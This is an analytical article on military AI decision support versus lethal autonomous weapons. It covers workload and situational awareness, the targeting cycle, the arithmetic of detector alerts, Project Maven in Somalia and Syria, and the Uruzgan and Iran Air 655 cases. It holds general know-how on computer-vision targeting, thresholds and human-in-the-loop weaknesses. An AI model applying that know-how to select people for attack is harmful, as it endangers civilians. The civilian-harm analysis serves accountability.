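# AI decision support in combat as an alternative to lethal autonomous weapons

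## What decision support and lethal autonomy mean

Military decision support systems are software that describes a situation, predicts how it will develop or recommends what to do about it, and leaves the decision to a person. The idea is old, but newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from examples and can sift through more drone video, satellite images and other surveillance data than any staff of analysts could. An autonomous weapon uses similar techniques, but once a person has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

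Armed forces want decision support and autonomous weapons for different reasons. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists the attractions of AI for commanders as faster processing of many kinds of data, automated mission planning and quicker predictions for targeting. Blanchard and Bruun write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that autonomous weapons appeal to armed forces for their reach, persistence and speed. Such weapons can keep working when jamming cuts their link to an operator or when the delay on the link is too long.

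One position in the debate over military AI holds that armed forces should adopt decision support but not lethal autonomous weapons. Whether they could do so in practice depends on whether AI can take over the watching and sorting in war while people keep the decision to kill. That is a question about both people and machines. Watching, sorting and deciding overlap in a real headquarters, so the terms need careful definition.

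### Awareness and load

In 1988 the engineer Mica Endsley defined situational awareness as perceiving what is around one, understanding what it means and anticipating what happens next. She called these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. A sentry who notices a truck on a road has reached level 1. Working out that the truck carries shells to a gun battery behind the hill is level 2, and expecting the battery to open fire again within the hour is level 3. The sentry can make a mistake at any level, for example by seeing the truck clearly but assuming it belongs to a farmer.

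*Situation Awareness*, a National Academies chapter on the US Army's Land Warrior equipment, divides what an infantry soldier needs to be aware of into local and global needs. Local needs include where a target is, whether it is friend, foe or neutral, what the ground is like, and any sign of an enemy moving close by. Global needs include the soldier's own position on the map, the movements of other units and the current orders from headquarters. Attention is limited, so becoming more aware of one thing can make a soldier less aware of another. A soldier absorbed in a map display may know exactly where the next company is but miss the faint noise of someone coming up behind.

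Teams have a similar problem. Endsley defines team situational awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that his or her job requires. If the officer directing the guns does not know about the truck, it does not help that someone else in the room does.

Cognitive load, or workload, is the demand a task places on a person's limited attention and memory. It affects awareness because a person has to hold new information in working memory while combining it with other information, and combat stress can reduce that capacity further. People with experience of a type of situation have a mental model of it, which directs their attention and spares them from working out how each piece of information fits together.

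Researchers usually measure load by asking. The common instrument is the Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at the Ames Research Center of NASA in the 1980s; *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) calls it the de facto method. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, drew on ratings of ten workload-related factors from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation. The finished index has six scales:

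- mental demand, or how much mental and perceptual activity the task took;
- physical demand;
- temporal demand, meaning time pressure;
- performance, or how well the person thinks the task went (a high score means badly);
- effort;
- frustration.

The person rates the task on each scale. He or she also goes through the scales in pairs, choosing from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, so each scale collects a weight between 0 and 5 and the weights add up to 15. The overall score is the weighted average:

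score = (sum of weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose a video analyst rates mental demand at 80 out of 100 (weight 5), temporal demand at 70 (weight 4), effort at 60 (weight 3), frustration at 50 (weight 2), performance at 40 (weight 1) and physical demand at 10 (weight 0). The ratings multiplied by their weights add up to 1,000, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of about 67. If new software takes over some of the searching and the mental demand rating falls to 50, with everything else unchanged, the score drops to about 57.

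That would be a relief for the analyst, but it would not show how much the analyst now notices, because the index records how hard the work felt. Endsley's account treats workload and situational awareness as separate quantities that can vary independently while load is low or moderate. A person may work hard and still misread the scene, or understand it with little effort because the display is well designed. Awareness tends to suffer at very high load, because the person can attend to only part of the information. It can also be poor at very low load, when a bored operator stops looking. A trial that reports only workload scores therefore leaves out situational awareness, which armed forces also hope these systems will improve.

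### The targeting cycle

A strike usually involves several decisions made over time. Military staffs work through a targeting cycle, the repeated steps of setting goals, finding targets, attacking them and assessing the result. Doctrines divide this cycle differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense American, NATO and Australian versions into four phases, and the table shows what each kind of system can do in each phase.

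| Phase | What the staff does | What decision support can do | What an autonomous weapon does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals | Sets the aims of the targeting effort | Little so far; wargames may shape aims indirectly | Nothing |
| 2. Target identification | Finds targets, draws up lists, picks the means of attack | Nominates and ranks targets, suggests munitions, estimates damage to civilians | Nothing |
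| 3. Mission execution | Finds the target on the ground and attacks it | Tracks the target, flags its location, compares courses of action | Identifies, selects and attacks |
| 4. Assessment | Judges the effect of the attack | Helps estimate damage and write reports | Nothing |

The phases overlap, and staffs move back and forth between them. Force is used against the target in phase 3, but the decision to use it can begin in phase 1 or 2, which complicates the promise that a person will keep the decision. An officer who approves an attack in phase 3 may be choosing from a list that software compiled in phase 2. Target nomination, which means proposing a person, vehicle or building for attack, has then already determined which targets the officer can consider.

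Autonomous weapons also depend on earlier human decisions, but these are more general. People decide in advance what type of object the weapon may attack, and they can limit where and when it may do so. For example, an operator may authorize attacks on "enemy air-defence radars in this valley before noon", and the weapon's sensors and software then determine that a particular radar fits that description. With decision support, a person also makes the decision about the particular radar.

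None of this requires AI. Some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons, and the United Nations talks on the subject have mostly declined to treat AI as part of the definition. What worries governments is that AI could let such weapons operate in cluttered, changing surroundings and attack individual people. Decision support is not a formal topic of those talks. As Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, explains, the reason is that in theory humans make the targeting decisions. (The legal wording of both definitions varies between states, and the differences matter later.)

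### Describing, predicting, recommending

A decision support system can describe, predict or recommend, and a single product can do one or all of these. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) illustrates the three functions in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned. A system might classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle (description), put 85 per cent confidence on its being an enemy battle tank that poses a threat (prediction), and propose striking it with long-range artillery (recommendation).

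Older systems followed rules that programmers wrote, so the same input always gave the same output and a user could in principle trace why. A machine-learning system instead compares sensor data with a model built from examples that people have labelled, and a figure such as 85 per cent expresses how good the match is. The figure's usefulness depends on how closely those examples resemble the actual battlefield, and an enemy has every reason to make the battlefield look different.

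The output of a decision support system combines more judgements as it moves from description towards recommendation. An analyst can check the label "armoured vehicle" against the image and disagree. A proposal to strike the vehicle with artillery depends on judgements about what the vehicle is, whose it is, whether it is dangerous and which weapon suits, and the user may see only the final proposal.

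### One truck through four functions

The targeting cycle divides a campaign into phases, and a single decision can be divided too. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree, so a system may be highly automated in one function and barely automated in another. An earlier scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation along a single line of ten steps, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides and acts without regard to the person.

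Imagine a drone above a road outside a town, with a truck on its video.

Information gathering can be automated to different degrees. With little automation, a soldier steers a drone's camera and watches the screen. With more, software keeps a truck in the middle of the frame when it turns off the road. With still more, software chooses which roads the drone films and which minutes of footage a person sees.

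*Analysing.* A soldier can identify the truck by eye, or computer vision (software that finds and labels objects in images or video) can draw a box around it labelled "truck". Drawing the user's eye to something the system has detected is called cueing. A more advanced system links the truck to other data, finds that it stopped at an ammunition depot yesterday, and predicts that it will reach a bridge in twelve minutes.

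*Choosing.* The software might list options, such as continued observation, a checkpoint at the bridge or an artillery strike. It might show only the highest-scoring one. Or it might select the strike and pass it on without human approval.

Acting on a target can be automated to different degrees. An officer can telephone an artillery battery, whose crew aims and fires the gun. Software can send the coordinates straight to the gun, which the crew then fires. A missile can steer itself to its target after a soldier launches it. In the most automated case, the system also launches the missile without anyone's approval.

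In its clearest form, decision support automates much of the gathering and analysis of information and gives some help with choosing, but a person makes the choice and orders the action. A fully autonomous weapon automates the gathering, analysis, choice and action. A missile that steers itself after launch blurs the boundary because a person makes the choice but the action is automated. Software that recommends only one option also blurs it, because someone who accepts that option has formally chosen, although the software ruled out most of the alternatives.

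Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers decide how much to automate each function by examining the effects on the operator's mental workload, situational awareness, complacency, and skills, which can fade without practice. They also wanted designers to consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. Wrongly attacking a truck full of people is among the most serious errors an engineer will have to consider.

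### How an error becomes a death

If the truck is carrying water to a village and the software classifies it as an ammunition carrier, that is a false positive, meaning the system flagged something it was not meant to flag.

If the system is an autonomous weapon, the error leads directly to harm, because the weapon attacks the truck unless something stops it. The safeguards therefore have to be limits set beforehand on target types, area and duration, or a switch that lets a supervisor stop the weapon in time. If the system is decision support, Blanchard and Bruun call the path to harm indirect, because nothing happens to the truck until a person believes the label and acts on it. The safeguard that matters is that person's ability to challenge, correct or disregard the output. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, weakens that ability.

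An indirect error need not concern the target. The truck may really be carrying shells, but the software may have missed the family in the house beside the road. The officer then identifies the truck correctly but underestimates the harm to civilians. This mistake is harder to catch by checking what the system flagged, because the family is missing from it.

How directly a decision support system's output leads to harm also depends on what the system is connected to. Some experimental programmes connect decision support to fire-control systems, so that the software aims the weapon and the user only has to fire. Harm still requires the user to act, but very few steps separate it from the software's output.

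### In the loop and on the loop

Arguments about decision support and lethal autonomy often use two phrases from engineering. A human *in the loop* has to approve an action before the machine takes it. For example, a gun does not fire on a truck until an officer agrees. A human *on the loop* supervises a machine that acts by itself, and can step in.

According to the National Academies, a supervisor on the loop is not expected to monitor events closely enough to intervene before an error occurs, but may still be able to turn the automation off or change how it behaves. That could be too late for the water truck, though it might save the next one. Blanchard and Bruun count a weapon as autonomous if it needs no human input to function, even if an operator watches it and can override it.

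An officer can be formally in the loop regardless of how long they looked or what else they could see. Whether someone is in the loop can also depend on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence system fires the same missiles in two modes. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and the operator engages it. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the target independently. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's configuration, its rules of engagement and the command over it can determine which category it belongs to. They suggest that policymakers look at how tasks pass between person and machine during a targeting cycle, and at who has the authority to approve an attack.

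## Relieving analysts who watch surveillance video

A drone can film a road for most of a day, and an analyst has to watch the video. For hours it may show only the road, and people get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. When a truck appears, the analyst has a few minutes to judge whether it matters, type a description into one chat window and answer questions in another. The workload therefore swings between very low and very high, and awareness suffers at both extremes. Armed forces hope computer vision can do most of the watching and alert a person when something appears.

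### What went wrong over Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, a US Army Special Forces team was operating in Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan while the crew of a Predator drone watched from a base in Nevada. The crew followed three vehicles and concluded that they were carrying insurgents hurrying to attack the soldiers. The passengers were 30 civilians, and an airstrike killed up to 23 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

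Many people besides the crew were watching. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, one video analyst watched the screen while another typed up their conclusions. Screeners forwarded the text by chat to a mission intelligence coordinator in a trailer in Nevada. Another analyst supplied geographical information, and a special operations headquarters in Kandahar also received the video. An observation thus had to pass through a typist, a screener and a coordinator before it could reach the soldiers in Afghanistan, and anyone along the way could shorten, reword or omit it.

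General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander in Afghanistan, ordered Major General Timothy McHale to investigate. According to a summary of McHale's findings published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, the commander on the ground waited several hours before the attack but still did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were heading. The drone crew's reports were inaccurate, and the command posts above him functioned poorly and failed to give him evidence that the vehicles were no threat. Stars and Stripes reported that observers had seen two children among the vehicles before the strike, but the drone operators "ignored or downplayed" the signs that these were civilians. McChrystal punished six officers.

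Overload can explain part of this. With so many people typing, reading and relaying messages, they can miss a remark about children among everything else on the screen. In its statement on the investigation, the US Air Force (2010) acknowledged discrepancies in communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making, and a long relay of tired people would produce such discrepancies.

The crew may also have seen a threat because they expected one. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the night from McHale's file. At 05:34 an AC-130 gunship supporting the soldiers had to leave, and its commander later told McHale that his crew knew its departure would put the soldiers in greater danger. "So it's us," the Predator pilot told his own crew. The controller directing aircraft from the ground had stressed that nobody could start bombing without positive identification,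 meaning confirmation that the people in the vehicles were a lawful target. That requirement exists to protect civilians, but it also gave everyone who feared for the soldiers a reason to look for weapons.

McHale's findings support expectation more directly than overload as an explanation, because people can downplay only what they have noticed. Software might relieve an overloaded analyst by finding and tracking vehicles, but the Predator crew had already been tracking these vehicles for hours. An automatic label reading "child" would have helped only if someone had passed it to the ground commander and he had taken it seriously.

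In other strikes too, doubts have failed to reach the person who fires. The Press Herald described a later strike that killed two American servicemen, the first known friendly-fire deaths from a drone attack. An analyst in Indiana questioned which way the men on the ground were shooting, but he could not hear the radio traffic that showed a strike was imminent, and the pilot never learned of his doubts. Said, the officer who investigated the 2021 Kabul strike that killed civilians, found that support teams could give the strike cell extra context only through a chat function. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that his recommendations included a procedure to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief.

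### From labelled images to an alert

To train computer vision software, people draw a box around each object in thousands of still images and give it a label such as "car", "truck", "person" or "building". Their labels limit what the software can distinguish. If they label every pickup a "truck", the software will not learn to tell a farmer's pickup from one that carries fighters. To label the two differently, they would need to know who was driving, which a picture taken from far above seldom shows.

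Training comes next. The software is a neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in an image and puts out boxes with labels. A training program compares these with the human boxes, measures the mismatch and shifts the adjustable numbers slightly so that the mismatch shrinks, and it repeats this over the whole collection many times. One common measure of how well two boxes agree is

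overlap = area that both boxes cover ÷ area that at least one box covers

Suppose a person drew a box 40 pixels wide and 20 high around a truck, and the software drew one of the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the overlap is 0.6. Engineers often count anything above 0.5 as a hit. The accuracy figure that people quote usually comes from testing the software on images kept out of its training. If the test images come from the same desert as the training images, the figure describes performance in that desert.

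The software attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each box it draws, and someone has to choose the threshold below which boxes are hidden. With a low threshold, it shows more trucks but also more haystacks mistaken for trucks. The score measures only resemblance to the training examples, so a score of 0.9 for "truck" does not mean that the truck is 90 per cent likely to be hostile.

At 30 frames a second, an hour of video contains 108,000 frames, so a detector that wrongly boxes a haystack in one frame out of 10,000 would do so about 11 times an hour. Tracking software reduces these false alarms by linking boxes across frames. It uses a truck's speed to estimate where the truck should be in the next frame, and treats the box closest to that spot as the same truck. Designers can require an object to persist for, say, 15 frames before the software alerts the analyst, which removes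 most of the brief false detections. Tracking also records where the truck has been. It can go wrong when two similar trucks pass each other or one drives under trees, and the software may then assign another vehicle's history to a civilian vehicle.

People write the rules that trigger the alerts. An analyst might ask for an alert whenever a truck stops near a certain bridge for more than five minutes. The analyst then looks at the video and accepts or dismisses the alert, and engineers can turn the dismissals into new training examples.

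The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics. General Jack Shanahan directed it, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran it day to day. Interviewed in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, traced Cukor's motives to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. As an intelligence officer, he had struggled to get orderly information about the roadside bombs that were killing Americans because the records were still analogue. He wanted to bypass the intelligence branch and deliver AI straight to the people who run operations. Maven could relieve video analysts, but Cukor had a larger purpose that brought the software's output closer to the decision to strike.

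In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson also cited American worry about China's military technology as one of the project's origins. Google was an early partner, but more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, and the company withdrew in 2018. The data company Palantir took Google's place, and its Maven Smart System later combined the detections with many other feeds on one display. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, that the first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia. By December 2017, eight months after the launch, US forces were using Maven's algorithms in Iraq and Syria and at Baledogle airbase in Somalia.

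### How often the alerts are right

According to Manson's book, the first generation of models, which dates from Project Maven's first years, had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the report in The Intercept that gives these figures, which do not refer to Somalia in particular.

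"Detection accuracy" is also a loose term. It might mean the share of real vehicles that the software finds, or the share of its boxes that contain a vehicle, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. By 2026, US Central Command's claims for its AI tools were about speed, which can improve without any gain in accuracy. Manson told Hendrix that the command credits the tools with cutting work that took hours or days, sometimes to seconds.

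A figure below 30 per cent also does not show that analysts would have done better. A fair comparison would give people and software the same footage and the same time to look, then count the errors of both. People do make errors. In 2026 a US missile strike hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 150 people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images, including new walls and a separate entrance. Albergotti thinks software would probably have caught them. That is plausible, since computers are good at comparing two pictures of the same place, but nobody has shown it for this case.

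Even an accurate detector can produce mostly wrong alerts. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles pass under a drone's camera and 100 of them are military. The detector finds 90 per cent of the military vehicles, so it gives 90 right alerts and misses 10. It wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which makes 495 wrong alerts. Of 585 alerts in total, about 15 per cent are right. As a formula,

share of alerts that are right = (m × f) ÷ (m × f + c × w)

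where m is the number of military vehicles, f the fraction of them that the detector finds, c the number of civilian vehicles and w the fraction of those that it wrongly flags. Here that is 90 ÷ (90 + 495).

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common military vehicles are. The table shows the same detector's results for four mixtures of traffic.

| Military vehicles among 10,000 | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
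|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 350 | 89% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The detector will look superb to an engineer who tests it on images that are half military, and good to an officer near a front line, where much of the traffic is military. In a province where insurgents live among farmers, its detections are wrong more than five times as often as they are right. Uruzgan and Somalia resemble that province far more than they resemble the engineer's test images.

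The detector still saves a great deal of work. If an analyst needed one minute to judge each vehicle, 10,000 vehicles would take about 167 hours and 585 alerts would take less than 10. The analyst would spend more than eight of those hours dismissing false positives, though, and after dismissing twenty in a row may dismiss a real alert too. And if the analyst looks only at alerts, nobody will look at the 10 military vehicles that the detector missed.

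With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alerts but misses more military vehicles. It might find only 70 of the 100 military vehicles and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the civilian ones, which is 99. The analyst then has 169 alerts to check, of which 41 per cent are correct. A commander who fears an ambush will want the low threshold, while one who fears killing civilians has reason to prefer the high one.

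The human check removes fewer mistakes than one might hope. Say the analyst confirms 90 per cent of the right alerts and dismisses 90 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 81 military vehicles and about 50 civilian ones, so that nearly four in ten of the vehicles that software and analyst agree on are civilian. Even this calculation assumes that the analyst and the software make unrelated mistakes. If the same kind of pickup fools both of them, or if the analyst leans on the software's label, the check is worth less. (Experiments on how people weigh machine advice show how often that happens, and they come up later.)

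A second sensor, a report from someone on the ground or more time with the vehicle in view could each improve these odds, provided that it does not repeat the first source's error. Commanders decide whether to use the time that software saves to gather such information or to attack more targets.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia is one place where outsiders have tried to see what happened to civilians after Maven arrived. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), which Namir Shabibi wrote for Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years up to Maven's arrival in December 2017 with the two years after it. The Intercept published it on 18 November 2026. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's second-hand summary of the study, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

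| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths rose more than threefold while strikes rose about 2.4 times. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By that estimate, the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher average number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

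The second part is less certain than the first. The difference between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 strikes being harmful is about six percentage points. With only 64 strikes in the earlier period, the standard error on that difference is about five points, so it could be due to chance. A single strike on a crowded house can also noticeably change a total of only 25 deaths.

Before 2017, American forces in Somalia needed near certainty that the target was present and that the attack would not harm civilians. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump lifted that requirement in March 2017 by designating parts of the country "areas of active hostilities". The change also moved the authority to approve strikes from the White House to lower levels of command, according to Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. These looser rules could account for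 both parts of the rise, because officers can approve more strikes and can do so with less assurance about who is nearby.

Maven could also have contributed to the number of strikes, because its goals included finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle. Looser rules and better target-finding would both act by increasing the number of strikes, so "more strikes" is not a competing explanation. The two could reinforce each other, since software that finds more candidate targets matters most when officers are free to attack more of them.

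The timing suggests that the rules were the main cause. According to Amnesty International, as reported in SpaceWar, strikes surged from April 2017, eight months before Maven reached Baledogle. Shabibi's earlier period includes those eight months, so it mixes strikes under the old and new rules, while the later period contains only strikes under the new ones. The average would probably have risen even without the software. Comparing April to December 2017 with the months just after would be a better test, although the numbers would be small. Strikes also grew sharply when Trump returned to office. Oladipo counts 144 in the first year of Trump's second term, more than half the total for his entire first term. Maven had been in service for years by then, so its introduction cannot explain that surge.

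The counts may be too high or too low. Airwars depends largely on local reports, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that it is hard to say whose aircraft attacked because several foreign forces operate in Somalia. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths over the whole campaign since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only reports that Airwars grades as fair or that US forces have confirmed. Shabibi's minimum for just four of those years totals 104. That suggests the study includes weaker allegations too, though later regrading could explain the difference.

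The US military counts five civilian deaths in the campaign, and there are reasons to think this is too low. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that relaxed targeting standards may lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. In June 2018 the Department of Defense told Congress that its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017. The Mail & Guardian's *Civilian body count grows as US intensifies its war in Somalia* (2019) reported that Amnesty disputed this claim after investigating five strikes. The military first announced that a strike on 1 April 2018 had killed five militants and no civilians. A year later it acknowledged two civilian deaths and blamed a reporting error. The Pulitzer Center (2023) published an investigation of a 2018 strike in which an American task force mistook a woman and a child for a man, much as people had misread what they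 saw in Uruzgan.

None of these sources can distinguish strikes that used Maven from those that did not, and the military may be unable to either. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent, reports that a spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had relied on AI. Without that record, nobody can compare similar strikes with and without the software, and the before-and-after totals cannot isolate its effect.

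The same gap undermines claims in the software's favour. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that a defence official told reporters the Maven Smart System gives civilians a "better layer of protection", and that the Pentagon had cut its centre for civilian protection from 40 staff to nine. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which seems right on the public record. Shabibi's numbers cannot establish the stronger claim that Maven raised the death toll.

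### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, Barakat Ahmad Barakat was going home in a van with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. By his account, they had spent the day working at an olive press, and the shortest way to his village was through Barisha. Helicopters attacked the van. Both friends died. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

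Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. In Shabibi's retelling, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, the Bureau of AI's entry in a register of AI incidents, classes the evidence as press reporting only, so for now the claim about the software's role depends on a journalist's sources.

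The US military disputes who the men were. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days afterwards that militants from outside the Islamic State had headed for the scene and that the van "displayed hostile intent", according to WFDD, a public radio station that carried an NPR investigation. Michigan Public's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) reported that in 2020 the Pentagon maintained the men were combatants, although it had found no weapons. The Pentagon's 14-page internal review considered evidence from NPR and Airwars and concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians. A member of Airwars criticized the review's reasoning in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*. In August 2024 the Pentagon acknowledged a new formal investigation, according to MPR News' *The Pentagon is reinvestigating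 if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi* (2024). Shabibi writes that the Pentagon never released the results.

If the published account is accurate, the software correctly flagged a vehicle. The alert would count as a success in a test of detection accuracy, or in any report on how computer vision helps overstretched observers. But the commander had to judge separately whether the people in the van were a danger to the soldiers, and he had very little time to do so in the middle of a raid. Without the alert, he might never have had to make that judgement. If the van had carried fighters, however, the same alert might have saved American lives, because the observers had missed the van.

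## Showing crews and soldiers what is around them

Like the commander at Barisha, who had very little time to judge a van, Captain Will Rogers of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had to decide quickly on 3 July 1988. He had less than four minutes to judge an aircraft approaching his ship over the Persian Gulf. He mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died.

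The Vincennes's radar had tracked the airliner correctly from take-off. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links a long-range radar to computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. Aegis recorded its measurements on tape, second by second, so investigators could compare the data on the crew's consoles with what the crew told one another.

### The airliner on the screens

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments from his superiors. The ship's own report after the shooting differed from its tapes on almost every important point.

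| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification code | Mode III only, which any aircraft can send | Mode II, a code the crew linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Type of aircraft | None (Aegis could not determine it) | F-14 |

The F-14 label began with a stray radio reply. A warship can send a signal asking an aircraft to identify itself, and a device on the aircraft answers with a code. The officer responsible for identification selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. His equipment kept listening to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds instead of following the airliner as it flew away. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered,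 helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far. The officer announced a possible F-14, and another operator tagged the airliner's symbol "F-14" on the ship's large screens.

Those screens were flat maps that could not show changes in altitude. Altitude appeared only among the figures on smaller readouts at each console. So the display that the captain and his senior officers shared showed a wrong label without the altitude readings that cast doubt on it.

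When the airliner was less than 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began calling out that it was descending. The air-warfare officer passed this on to the captain, Rogers, without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of his guns had jammed, the ship was turning so hard that books fell off the desks, and he depended on what people told him. One man jumped up and suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

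Navy medical specialists attributed the false reports to "scenario fulfillment," in which men convinced that an attack was coming unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also thought it possible that the petty officer had read out only the distance, which was shrinking, and that his listeners had taken it for altitude. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a different account. The computer first numbered the airliner 4474, then renumbered it 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

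The 1988 timeline contains a hint of this. About two minutes before the missiles hit, a console operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of track numbers, but only in the sense of two aircraft carrying the same number at the same moment. Using an out-of-date number is a different mistake, and a captain could make it without distorted thinking.

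Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data system alone.

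The captain of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, noted the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he took it for an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own. His ship was not in the aircraft's path, so the comparison does not prove that a calmer crew on the Vincennes would have held fire. It does show that a ship's reputation for superior equipment can keep an officer on another ship from sharing a correct judgement.

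Writers on military AI still use the case, sometimes wrongly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites it as an example of algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's output when following it would have been better. The paper claims that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Crowe's comments contradict this. Aegis had never been able to identify an aircraft's type, and people still had to judge that themselves. The crew neglected measurements, but they had no machine identification to reject. The Mode III code did not settle the matter either, because a fighter can send it too.

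### A display for decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and make the identification equipment follow the aircraft an operator has selected. He also wanted research on stress. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

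The research became a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. It drew lessons from the shooting down of Flight 655 and from the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark, whose captain had decided that an approaching aircraft was harmless before its missiles killed members of his crew. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) explains that about a dozen variables help crews judge what an aircraft is and what it intends, but most have values that overlap between threatening and harmless aircraft. Crews seldom worry about aircraft above 20,000 feet and worry more about those below 10,000, but many aircraft fly in between, as Flight 655 did.

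The researchers began by watching experienced officers work through simulated crises. The officers seldom listed and weighed options. In 87 per cent of the exchanges in which they assessed a situation, they matched it to something they had met before, and in 12 per cent they built a story to explain facts that did not fit together. They also made memory errors, such as confusing track 7003 with track 7033, remembering a climbing aircraft as descending, or keeping a first impression after the evidence had changed. Practised crews made these errors in a simulator, which makes it harder to attribute the Vincennes errors to one unusually poor team.

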